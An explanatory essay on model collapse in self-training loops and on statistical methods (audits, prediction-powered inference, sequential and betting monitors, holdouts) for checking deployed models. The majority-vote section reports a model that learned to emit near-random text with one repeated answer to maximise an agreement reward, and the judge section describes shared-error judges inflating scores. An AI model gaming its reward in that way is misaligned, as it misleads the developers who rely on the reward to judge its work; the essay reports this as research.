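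Many models learn from each other's text on the web. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), whether a model collapses depends on its exposure to unstable sources, either directly or through other models. A model can train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing if the model that wrote the text learned only from stable sources.

Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) showed that even a tiny share of synthetic data can mean that a larger training set no longer improves the model, according to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026). This is compatible with the proofs about accumulation because "collapse" has two meanings here. In the proofs it means that errors grow from one generation to the next, and in Dohmatob and colleagues' result it means that more data no longer helps, so a model can avoid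 the first problem and still have the second.

### Radiology reports that nobody checked

Hospitals already use language models to draft notes, and later models may train on those notes. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested what could happen if nobody corrected the notes. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on real chest X-ray reports and had it write 5,000 reports. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on those reports alone, had that copy write the next 5,000, and continued for four generations. They started from a fresh copy each time, so the damage they found could not have come from overtraining a single network.

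The last model had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own reports, close to the minimum of 1, which means it could predict them very easily. On real reports it averaged 211.5, 39 times the first model's average. A hospital that tested the last model on the same AI-written records would have judged it nearly perfect.

| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports after four generations |
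|---|---|
| 5,000 synthetic reports | 211.5 |
| Synthetic reports, increasing to 25,000 | 346.6 |
| 25% real reports | 8.2 |
| 50% real reports | 6.8 |
| 75% real reports | 6.2 |

The figure of 211.5 has a standard deviation of 209, so its exact size means little, but adding real reports clearly removed most of the damage by this measure, while adding synthetic ones did not help. Variety was harder to restore, as the model with 25% real reports used a vocabulary of only 43 words.

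In another experiment, a model wrote reports about 9,781 real X-ray images. Each generation trained on the real images and the previous generation's reports. The rate at which reports gave "no acute findings" despite a critical abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The real images did not prevent this increase, because the reports used as labels came from inside the loop.

Simple measures of variety can also be misleading. When the researchers used a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on notes from an eye clinic, its vocabulary more than tripled, but the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% rarer. Review by physicians was more reliable. Two physicians who corrected 100 AI-written discharge summaries had to rewrite 57% of the text from the first generation and 88% from the third and fourth.

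Real contamination would probably be slower, as He, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge, because hospitals keep their old records and doctors edit many drafts. Some of the paper's numbers differ between its text and its captions. The study is good evidence of what an unchecked loop can do, but it doesn't measure how far hospital records have already deteriorated.

### Training on a majority vote

Some problems are easier to check than to solve. Finding the two prime factors of a very long number may be impractical, but anyone with a computer can multiply two proposed factors to check them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. A model that recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them can learn from its own outputs by making many attempts, picking the best and training on them.

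A majority vote is a simple way to pick an answer. Suppose a model solves a maths problem in 40% of its attempts, and its wrong answers are all different. In 32 attempts the right answer will almost certainly be the most common, so the vote is much more reliable than a single attempt. But if 45% of the attempts end in the same wrong answer, the vote will be wrong more often than right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so the vote is least reliable on the hard problems, where developers would most like to do without human answers.

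*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used such votes for reinforcement learning. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote 32 solutions to each problem. Each solution whose answer matched the most common one earned a reward of 1, and the others earned 0. On two collections of problems, the trained model's peak accuracy was about double the original model's and matched the accuracy reached by training with the correct answers.

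On a third collection, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while a model trained with the correct answers kept improving. As accuracy fell, the reward suddenly jumped. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earned the highest possible reward because the reward was based on agreement between answers.

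### Sharpening

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the gains and the collapse by a single process, which they call sharpening. Let p be the share of attempts that give the most common answer. If training maximised the reward completely, the new share would be

p_new = p · exp(1/β) / [ p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p ]

where β sets how strongly training resists changes to the model. With β = 1, a share of 40% grows to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. (Actual training goes only part of the way at each step.) As long as the same answer stays in the lead, its share tends to 100%. The formula has no term for whether the answer is correct. On problems where the most common answer is right, single attempts become much more accurate, and on the others the right answer disappears.

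They also trained a model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with its own confidence as the reward. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

With larger sets of problems, performance rose and then fell under all five self-rewards tested. One rewarded the model for the probability of its whole answer. Each extra word multiplies that probability by a number below 1, so the model's answers became too short. Rewards for low uncertainty per word led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Majority voting lasted longer, but even the most stable settings collapsed at around 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a similar pattern in every model it tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and that model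 also collapsed when the reward was its own confidence instead of a majority vote.

Small training sets are an exception. He, Zuo and colleagues saw no collapse in 600 steps when training on 32 or 128 problems, but training did collapse with 512 or more. When they trained on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong, the model still improved on other competition problems. Some of the early gains may come from learning to present answers in the expected format, an explanation they cite from earlier work, and a model can learn the format without correct answers.

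### Do the loop's own figures give a warning?

The reward gives no warning of the collapse, because it rises while the collapse happens. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared training on majority votes with training on correct answers. Agreement between the model's attempts rose much faster when it was trained on votes, but accuracy did not rise along with agreement.

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs of decline in R-Zero, a system in which one model writes questions and another learns from majority votes on its own answers. The first model gets the highest reward when about half of the second model's attempts agree, which trains it to write questions that the second finds hard. Over 15 rounds, accuracy on separate problems peaked at round 4 and began a lasting decline at round 9. They tracked four common measures: the variance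 of the rewards, the randomness of the model's choices, and two measures of variety in its text. All four fluctuated without signalling the decline.

A measure of their own did better. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then calculated

C = average surprise at the next round's text − average surprise at this round's text

Surprise here is the negative log probability per word (or part of a word) under the small model. C reached zero at round 3, one round before the peak and six before the decline, so a signal from inside the loop can sometimes give a warning. But C measures whether the text is new, and new text can be wrong. C would probably rise if a model suddenly began writing random text, as Shafayat and colleagues' model did.

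Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of problems with known answers only to decide when to stop training. The model would still learn entirely from its own votes, but the developer would use an outside signal to choose which version to keep.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

A developer can also have a language model judge each answer instead of counting votes. Suppose that a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and that the judge approves all 80. A judge whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's might also approve 2 of the 20 wrong answers. A judge from the same family, with much the same training data and misconceptions, might approve 18. A developer who sees only the verdicts would see 82% of answers approved by the first judge and 98% by the second, so the worse judge makes the model look better. Training the model on the second judge's verdicts then encourages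 the mistakes that this judge cannot detect.

A bigger panel doesn't help if its members make the same mistakes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes refinements such as filtering out uncertain votes or adding a second, slowly changing copy of the model as a teacher. These reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

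*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals that systems use to improve themselves, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's own assessment at the bottom. Demonstrated improvements follow roughly the same order. The survey also cites an influential earlier finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse.

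Even so, a model can be a useful judge of itself when checking is easy enough. He, Zuo and colleagues had the same model write and judge solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the model found wrong solutions that its own check accepted, but they then recovered, and the solutions kept improving. A version trained to follow instructions went from just above 60% correct to more than 80%. The untuned version succeeded with only one of two wordings of the judging prompt.

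The researchers count this as an external reward because the arithmetic is easy to verify. But the model itself gave the verdicts, so the loop was closed, and it worked because the model could do the arithmetic. Checking a medical diagnosis may be as hard as making one, and the same mistaken belief can cause errors in both.

### Training with an exact verifier

In some fields, a program can check the model's output. An interpreter runs code on test cases, and a proof checker checks each step of a proof. Such a verifier doesn't share the model's errors, and its standard doesn't change as the model learns.

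Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, asked whether a model trained this way gains new abilities or just uses its existing ones more reliably. The tasks were small text transformations of the kind people do in spreadsheets, such as turning full names into initials. The model, Qwen3-4B, saw two examples of each transformation and wrote short programs to perform it. An interpreter ran the programs on those examples and others. Strozzi kept only the programs that passed, trained the next version of the model on them, and did this twice. No larger model or human supplied any answers.

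| Tasks | Model | Solved within 8 attempts | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Original | 46.0% | 68.0% |
| Easier | After self-training | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder | Original | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| Harder | After self-training | 46.0% | 52.5% |

With 8 attempts, the self-trained model solved more tasks than the original, but with 64 attempts the original solved more. The same reversal occurred in all four repetitions of the training. Strozzi calls this amplification. The model began to find some previously rare solutions often and stopped finding some others. Compounding would instead mean that the gains accelerated or that the model solved tasks the original couldn't solve even with many attempts.

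This result comes from one small model on one kind of task, after only two rounds. Strozzi cites the ProRL study, in which a model trained with much longer reinforcement learning, and with measures to keep it exploring, solved problems that the original model never solved. An exact verifier rejects wrong answers, but it can't reward a solution that the model never tries.

An automatic grader does not keep training stable either. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for programs that passed such a grader. In one run, the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. Scores in shorter runs with other random seeds also rose and then fell. The developer can see this failure because the grader's score falls with the model's ability, whereas a majority-vote reward rises as ability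 falls. When Lin stopped each stage soon after the expected peak and carried the best version forward, the model ended at 22.2% on average, compared with 11.8% without these steps.

### What a proof checker certifies

The most impressive results with exact verifiers are in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on November 20, 2026. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

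A model working with an exact checker can therefore reach results that no human text contained. But the proof doesn't show whether gains from self-training compound, because a checker can also pick a correct proof out of a huge number of failed attempts after training, and Alpöge guided much of the approach.

Lean certifies that a formal statement follows from its axioms and definitions, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who chose natural numbers by mistake could validly prove a theorem quite different from the one they intended. A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, and check that the proof adds no axioms of its own. For the Riemann hypothesis, nobody has to read the 17 million lines, and these checks are manageable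 because the statement is short and mathematicians agree on what it means.

Stating what software should do is harder. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 software libraries. One result is that single-threaded test programs built from one library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This result does not cover larger inputs, multiple threads, or whether the library calculates the right thing.

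Strozzi's tasks make this gap measurable. Within 64 attempts, the original model found a program that fitted both visible examples for 79% of the easier tasks, but it found one that also worked on the other examples for only 68%. For the 11% of tasks that make up the difference, the interpreter's check that the programs fitted the visible examples was correct, but two examples did not fully specify the task.

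### How little outside information is enough?

In simple models, the least that can prevent collapse is remarkably small. Jangjoo and colleagues show that a single real data point in each round can be enough, however many self-generated points surround it. With more self-generated points, the real one has less influence, but the random error in each round shrinks to the same extent. For a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ, their formula implies that the fitted mean typically differs from the true one by

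σ / √(2m)

where m is the number of real points per round. One real point keeps the error at around 0.7σ, which prevents collapse but leaves a poor estimate. Reducing it to 0.07σ takes 100 real points per round, and more synthetic data can't replace them.

Some models can also avoid collapse without outside data if the developer adds a penalty that favours certain parameter values. But in Jangjoo and colleagues' formula, the long-run result then depends only on that penalty, so the stable model reflects the developer's assumptions rather than the original data.

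There is no comparable formula for large language models. In the radiology experiment, making a quarter of the data real reports prevented most of the rise in perplexity, but He, Xiang and colleagues think that half to three quarters may be necessary to also preserve variety. The amount needed also depends on what the outside information is for. A few hundred problems with known answers might be enough to decide when to stop training, but teaching a model new facts requires a source of them.

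Real data can also go out of date. Radiologists wrote that experiment's chest X-ray reports between 2011 and 2016. Including those reports in every generation's training data can help a model retain information about collapsed lungs, but none of them describes a case of Covid-19.

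## How can labels, experiments and independent checks be built into a running system?

Old X-ray reports are real data, but they can't show what has changed since they were written. To notice such changes, an operator needs to keep getting outside information while the system runs. That information costs money, so it matters how little is enough and which errors it can reveal.

### Audit samples

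The simplest source is an audit sample, which consists of cases chosen at random, whatever the system said about them, and labelled independently. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the operator needs about

n = 1.96² · p · (1 − p) / m²

labelled cases. For an error rate of around 10% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that comes to 865. The number is about the same whether the system handles a hundred thousand cases a month or ten million. If each check takes ten minutes, the audit takes about 144 hours of work.

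Rare errors take more checks to rule out. If a system makes a serious mistake in 1 case out of 1,000, the chance that n random cases contain none is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. So an operator who finds no serious mistake in about 3,000 random cases can rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. After 865 clean cases, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 290 at the same confidence level.

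Operators often save effort by checking only the cases in which the model has low confidence. This works well for correcting individual mistakes, but it is a poor way to measure how many the model makes overall. Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases a month. It gets 300 of its 1,000 low-confidence cases wrong, and 360 of the other 9,000. Then the world changes, and the errors among the high-confidence cases rise to 1,080. Staff who check only the low-confidence cases still find 300 mistakes, the same as the month before. A random audit of 865 of all the cases would find about 119 mistakes, up from about 57 before the change.

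### How predictions can stretch a few labels

Labels are expensive and predictions are cheap, so it is tempting to let a second model do the auditing. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. A model f predicts the label for a large number N of unlabelled cases, and the n labelled cases show how far off those predictions tend to be:

estimate = average of f over the N unlabelled cases − average of (f − y) over the n labelled cases

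The estimate is right on average even if f is badly biased, because the second term measures the bias and removes it. The 95% margin is

1.96 · √[ variance of (f − y) / n + variance of f / N ]

For example, a company wants to know how often its support chatbot gives wrong answers. A second model flags 7% of 100,000 answers as wrong. Staff check 500 other answers, chosen at random, and find that 50 are wrong. The second model flags 25 of those 50 and 5 of the correct answers, so it flags 6% of the sample, although 10% of the answers are wrong. The company adds the missing 4 points to the 7% and gets 11%, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. The staff's checks alone would give a margin of 2.6 points, and the company would need about 770 checks to reduce that to 2.1.

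Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on six scientific analyses and counted the labels needed to reach a statistically significant answer. The savings ranged from 15% to 60%. Four of the six were:

| Question | Labels alone | Labels and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Are certain protein modifications more common in disordered regions? | 799 | 316 |
| Do more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms? | 449 | 189 |
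| Is the median expression of a yeast gene above a set level? | 900 | 764 |
| Has the Amazon lost any forest? | 35 | 21 |

They also tried treating the predictions as if they were labels. In every analysis, this gave a confidence interval that missed the true value.

A later version, *PPI++* (2023), adds a weight λ that sets how much the estimate relies on the predictions. With the best possible λ, the predictions can't make the estimate less precise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that, when there are many more unlabelled cases than labelled ones, this λ saves a share of labels of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predictions and labels. In the chatbot example ρ is 0.62, so the company could save at most 38%. The paper also reports a test of the method on machine translation, where people's quality scores are the labels. With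 one automatic score used alone, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Adding a small number of human scores raised this to nearly 95%.

In practice the operator has to estimate λ from the same few labels, and weak predictions can then make the result less accurate than using the labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for one version of the method. The correlation between predictions and labels should be at least 1/√(n/2 − 2), where n is the number of labels. This minimum is 0.35 for 20 labels and 0.14 for 100.

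When the newest language models are tested, a model's judgments can replace only some of the labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, when answers are either right or wrong and a model judges them, no unbiased method can make the labels count for more than 1/(1 − ρ²) times their number. If the judge is right no more often than the model it judges, that factor is at most 2, so the audit of 865 cases would still need at least 433 labels, even with a billion verdicts from the judge. In the paper's experiments, the factor rarely passed 2, and did so clearly only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The factor can be larger when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

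A high rate of agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee any saving. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge approves a random 90% of its answers. The judge's verdicts are correct in 82% of cases and its approval rate matches the model's accuracy, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong.

### Checking continuously

A single audit describes only the period it covers. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They say that when hospitals do check, clinicians often review average performance by hand and at irregular intervals.

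Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a hospital tests every month whether its model's error rate has risen, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If nothing changes and the monthly samples are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the hospital would take longer to detect real failures.

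Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this with a bound that holds at all times at once. The operator raises an alarm when

L_t > U₀ + ε

Here U₀ is an upper bound on the model's error rate before release, L_t is a lower bound on its average error rate since release, and ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, which the operator chooses in advance, however long the monitor runs and however often anyone checks it. The method uses labels, so it can detect concept drift, which no monitor of the inputs alone can do. Labels that arrive late or in batches delay the alarm but don't invalidate the guarantee.

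It also raises no alarm for harmless changes. In one test, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave a network handwritten digits that they had blurred, crossed with zigzag lines or moved. Only moving the digits consistently set off the alarm, although to a person this looks like the mildest change. When they added fog to photographs, only the thickest fog consistently set it off.

Because L_t bounds an average over the model's whole time in use, a long good record can hide a sudden failure. Suppose a model has had an error rate of 5% for two years when the rate jumps to 15%. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the average takes six months to reach the alarm level of 7%, even if the operator measures every error perfectly. One remedy is to start a new test at regular intervals, but then the operator can no longer limit the chance of ever having a false alarm, only how often false alarms occur.

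Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add predictions to this kind of monitor. At each step, their monitor received 1 labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones, for which another model supplied the missing labels. These were the steps at which the average error passed the limit and at which each monitor raised an alarm:

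| Task | Limit passed | With predictions | Labels only | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | 600 | 760 | 800 | No alarm |
| Questions to a language model | 280 | 500 | 530 | Not reported |

The predictions brought the alarm forward modestly, and a better model for the missing labels brought it forward further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues normally allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a hospital that allowed only 1% would wait longer for an alarm. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library with a similar monitor for weekly batches. GLIDE's guarantee is approximate and needs a reasonable number of labels in every batch.

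### Betting against the old world

Another family of monitors, conformal test martingales, treats monitoring as a bet. For each new case, the monitor calculates a score, such as the difference between the true answer and the prediction. It then ranks the score among all scores so far and converts the rank into a number p between 0 and 1. If the cases still come from the same distribution as before, every value of p is equally likely. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and after each case multiplies it by

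1 + e · (p − 0.5)

where e is −1 for a bet on low values, 1 for a bet on high values and 0 for no bet. As long as nothing has changed, the bet is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches c units is at most 1/c. An operator who raises an alarm at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. If the world changes so that p is always around 0.1, a bettor who backs low values gains 40% per case and passes 100 units after 14 cases.

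Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Retrain or not retrain*, using models that had learned to predict the quality of white wines and then received red ones. When the score was the signed error of a neural network, the alarm came within 55 red wines in half of the runs. When the score was the size of the error and the model was of a different kind, the median was 720 red wines, and in at least a quarter of the runs the alarm never came. The choice of score can therefore matter more than the rest of the method.

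A bettor who keeps betting in a stable world gradually loses money. If 1 unit has shrunk to 0.001 by the time the world changes, it has to grow 100,000-fold before the alarm sounds. Vovk and colleagues avoid this delay by comparing the bettor's current money with its lowest earlier level. This method also gives up the guarantee against ever having a false alarm.

These monitors detect changes in the pattern of scores, but not all such changes are harmful. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate harmful changes from harmless ones by running two bets. One uses only the inputs. The other also uses labels, and reweights the old cases when the first bet detects a mild change in the inputs. Suppose a sepsis model is applied to more young adults than before, and it predicts their risk well. The weights adapt, and the monitor raises no alarm. If a new microbe makes children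 much sicker, the second bet raises an alarm while the first does not, which points to concept drift. If the patients are much older than any in the training data, reweighting cannot make up for the missing cases, so the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor behaved this way in simulations of all three situations.

### Approving some applicants at random

An audit can't provide labels for applicants the lender refused, so the lender has to create those labels by approving some of these applicants at random.

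Suppose it keeps approving the 600 applicants with the lowest estimated risk and also approves a random 5% of the other 400. That adds 20 loans a month. Under inverse-probability weighting, each of them counts 20 times:

estimated default rate of all applicants = (1/N) · [ sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the approved applicants ]

Here N is the number of applicants, yᵢ is 1 if borrower i defaults and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that the lender would approve that borrower. In an ordinary month, 30 of the 600 regular borrowers default. If 280 of the other 400 applicants would repay, about 6 of the 20 random borrowers default, and the estimate is (30 + 6 · 20)/1,000 = 15%. The lender must record πᵢ when it makes the decision, because it may not be able to reconstruct that probability later.

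One month's estimate is very noisy, since each extra default among the 20 random loans moves it by 2 points. After a year, the lender has 240 such loans and can estimate the default rate among applicants it would normally refuse, to within about 6 points. If a default costs €5,000 and a repaid loan earns €500, the random loans lose the lender about €23,000 a month. Losses can be much higher, since about two thirds of the loans went bad when the lender Monedo approved applicants at random.

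The lender can save money by varying the probability of approval. It might approve 10% of the applicants just below its cut-off and 1% of the riskiest. But a loan with a 1% chance of approval counts 100 times, so a single default can change the whole result. Excluding the riskiest applicants saves the most money, but then the lender learns nothing about them. Auditors can check difficult cases more often than easy ones and apply the same weighting, provided every case has a known, nonzero chance of being checked. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) does this and also chooses which models to use for each case, under a single budget for labels and predictions.

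Random approval can also harm applicants. Two people with identical forms may get different answers, which is hard to justify to the one who is refused. The one who gets the loan may end up worse off if it leads to debt and a damaged credit record. Smaller loans would limit the harm, but the labels would then show only how people repay small loans. In some fields random approval would be unacceptable, and criminal courts, for example, could hardly release defendants by lottery.

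### Groups that the system leaves alone

A lender that approves some applicants at random learns about the cases its model rejects. An operator can also set aside a small, random share of cases as a holdout group and handle them without the model, to learn what happens when the system doesn't act at all.

Hiding predictions for a random sample of cases can expose an error that doesn't show up even in complete and immediate labels. For example, the website's house valuations had settled €20,000 above a falling market, but sale prices followed the valuations and stayed within €2,000 of them. If the website hid its valuations for a random 5% of houses, their sellers would have to rely on the market, and those houses would sell for about €20,000 less than the hidden valuations. The test works only if the sellers can't look up the valuation of the house next door.

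Detecting a small effect requires many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a system reduces bad outcomes from 10% to 9%, an operator needs about 13,500 cases with the system and the same number without it. A large online shop gets that many in a morning, but a hospital ward may never get them and would have to run the experiment with other hospitals.

A holdout group also has to stay separate. If doctors learn from the model's alerts and change how they treat holdout patients too, the measured benefit will be too small. The operator should keep the group's data apart, or at least mark it clearly, because these are the only recent cases that the model didn't influence.

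### Outcomes that arrive late

Even when a lender approves borrowers at random, it takes a year to learn whether they will default. Such delays can make it harder to notice that a model is getting worse. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a classifier that handles 300 cases a day while the world gradually changes. The classifier's precision falls from 0.78 to below 0.70, and the monitors that don't use labels give no reliable signal. With immediate labels, an alarm goes off soon after the decline begins. With labels a week late, it goes off a few steps later. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it doesn't go off before the simulation ends.

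The usual remedy is a proxy, an earlier event that tends to go along with the outcome. The lender could count borrowers who miss a payment in their first three months. Suppose that in ordinary years 10% of borrowers do so, that 32% of these later default, and that 2% of the others do. That adds up to the usual 5%. When the recession begins, the lender can apply the same percentages to the new borrowers:

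| Situation | Missed an early payment | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Recession | 20% | 8% | 10% |
| Recession, first payments postponed | 5% | 3.5% | 10% |

In the second row, the proxy gives a useful warning nine months early but understates the problem, because borrowers who miss a payment are now less likely to recover. In the third row, the lender has let struggling borrowers postpone their first payments, so fewer people miss one and business looks better than ever by the proxy. The lender learned the link between proxy and outcome from old data, so that link can drift like any other learned relation.

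Prediction-powered inference can correct a proxy, but its basic form assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. Last year's loans show how the proxy erred then, so to correct it now, the lender needs early information on a random sample of this year's borrowers. For instance, it could ask 100 of them each month for a recent payslip. Payslips are also only a proxy for repayment, but the lender's rules about missed payments don't affect them.

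Chatbot operators often use complaints or ratings as a proxy for whether answers are correct. But users choose when to leave this feedback, and someone who believed a wrong answer has no reason to complain. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review, recommends recording predictions, labels, human feedback and business results separately, because each supports a different claim.

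### Why independent errors matter more than extra checkers

When true labels are unavailable, an operator can add a second sensor or a second opinion. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the second source fails in the same cases as the first.

Suppose a car's camera misses 10% of obstacles, including 6% that it misses because of fog, which blinds every camera. A car with ten such cameras still misses at least 6%. A radar that misses 20% of obstacles is worse than any one of the cameras. But if its failures are independent of the camera's, one camera and the radar together miss only 2% (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02).

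A similar rule holds for a panel of judges who each score the same answers. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation r, the average of k judges is as precise as the average of

k / [ 1 + (k − 1) · r ]

independent judges. With r = 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under 2.

Shared errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose that an older model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and that a developer uses its answers as the answer key. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so it is better. But A shares 15 wrong answers with the key and scores 95, while B shares only 5 and scores 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when questions have two possible answers and the newer models get right everything that the older one does. They also had Llama 3 70B supply the answer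 key for a multiple-choice exam on which it was 79% accurate. The resulting order of ten leading models from mid-2024 was very different from the true one.

An audit sample can show whether two checkers make errors independently. If each is wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both should be wrong in about 10 of 1,000 audited cases. If both are wrong in 60, they share most of their errors, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly uses a small labelled sample to estimate how often a judge model catches real failures and how often it raises false alarms. It then accounts for both rates when testing a model on a large unlabelled set.

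A checker is more likely to be independent if it uses different information from the model it checks. A lender can compare its risk scores with national unemployment figures, and an engineer can compare a model's forecast of a bridge's condition with readings from a strain gauge on the bridge. Two language models from different companies may have learned from much the same web pages, which would make them less independent. When two independent checkers disagree, at least one is wrong, but the operator still needs a label for that case to find out which.

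### Acting on what the labels show

Once labels reveal a problem, the operator can widen the system's stated uncertainty, retrain the model or go back to an earlier one.

Widening is the fastest. Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a range that should contain the right answer, say, 90% of the time. If 90% of recent sale prices were within €30,000 of a website's valuations, the website can state each valuation as a range of €30,000 either way. This fails when the market changes, because the errors grow and the ranges don't. Adaptive conformal prediction therefore adjusts the ranges after every sale:

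α_next = α_now + γ · (0.1 − miss)

The share of past errors that the range leaves out is α, so a lower α gives a wider range. The value of miss is 1 if the latest price fell outside its range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so α can stay level only if one price in ten is a miss. Adding up the changes over T sales gives

average miss rate − 0.1 = (α_first − α_last) / (γ · T)

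If α reaches 0, the range includes every possible price, so there are no misses and α rises again. If α reaches 1, the range is empty, so every sale is a miss and α falls. α therefore never moves far outside 0 to 1, and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows, however the market behaves. After 10,000 sales, the average miss rate is within about 1 percentage point of the 10% target.

The guarantee holds only on average over time, so the ranges could be right for nearly every flat and wrong for most farms. They also depend entirely on the labels. On the website whose valuations influence sale prices, nearly every property would sell for close to its valuation, and the method would make the ranges very narrow around figures that were €20,000 too high. Ranges based on the holdout group would not have this problem.

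Retraining can correct the model itself, but it takes many more labels than detecting the problem does. The lender should include its randomly approved loans, with their weights, in the training data, since they are its only evidence about people it would normally refuse. It should also keep part of every audit sample out of training so it can still measure the new model's error. Vovk and colleagues suggest retraining when a betting monitor raises an alarm instead of on a fixed schedule. If the model still predicts well after the inputs have changed, a score based on its errors stays normal, so the lender doesn't have to retrain it.

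Returning to the previous version, known as a rollback, works well after a bad update but poorly in a recession, because the previous version also learned from data that predates the recession. To decide whether to roll back, the operator can run both versions on the same recent cases. Only the cases on which they differ affect the comparison, because when they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong. If two versions differ on 50 of 1,000 random cases, 50 labels are enough to find out which did better on all 1,000. Gao and colleagues found a similar advantage in using the same sentences when people score translations. Testing two systems on different sentences increased the variance of the comparison by 16% to 181%.

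The operator can roll back to an earlier version only if they have kept the old weights, the code that prepares the inputs and the old decision thresholds. If no earlier version is good enough, the operator has to use a simpler rule or have people make the decisions until new labels arrive.

### Which check for which error

Costs vary between fields, but the cheapest check that can reveal an error usually depends on where the error leaves a trace:

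| Kind of error | Cheapest option that can reveal it | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A broken data feed | Automatic checks of the inputs and of each processing step | Wrong values that look normal |
| Unfamiliar inputs | A detector or two-sample test, then labels for some flagged cases | Familiar inputs whose right answer has changed |
| Confident mistakes | A random audit sample | Very rare mistakes and small groups |
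| Gradual concept drift, with prompt labels | A sequential test on a steady stream of random labels | Sudden failures after a long good record, for a while |
| Concept drift, with labels a year late | A proxy, checked against early information on a random sample | Changes that affect neither |
| Good applicants refused | Random approval of a small share | Groups with no chance of approval |
| Predictions that bring about their own outcomes | A random holdout group | Small effects, and effects that spread to the holdout group |
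| Mistakes shared by a model and its judge | A sensor or expert that uses different information | Mistakes common to all of them |
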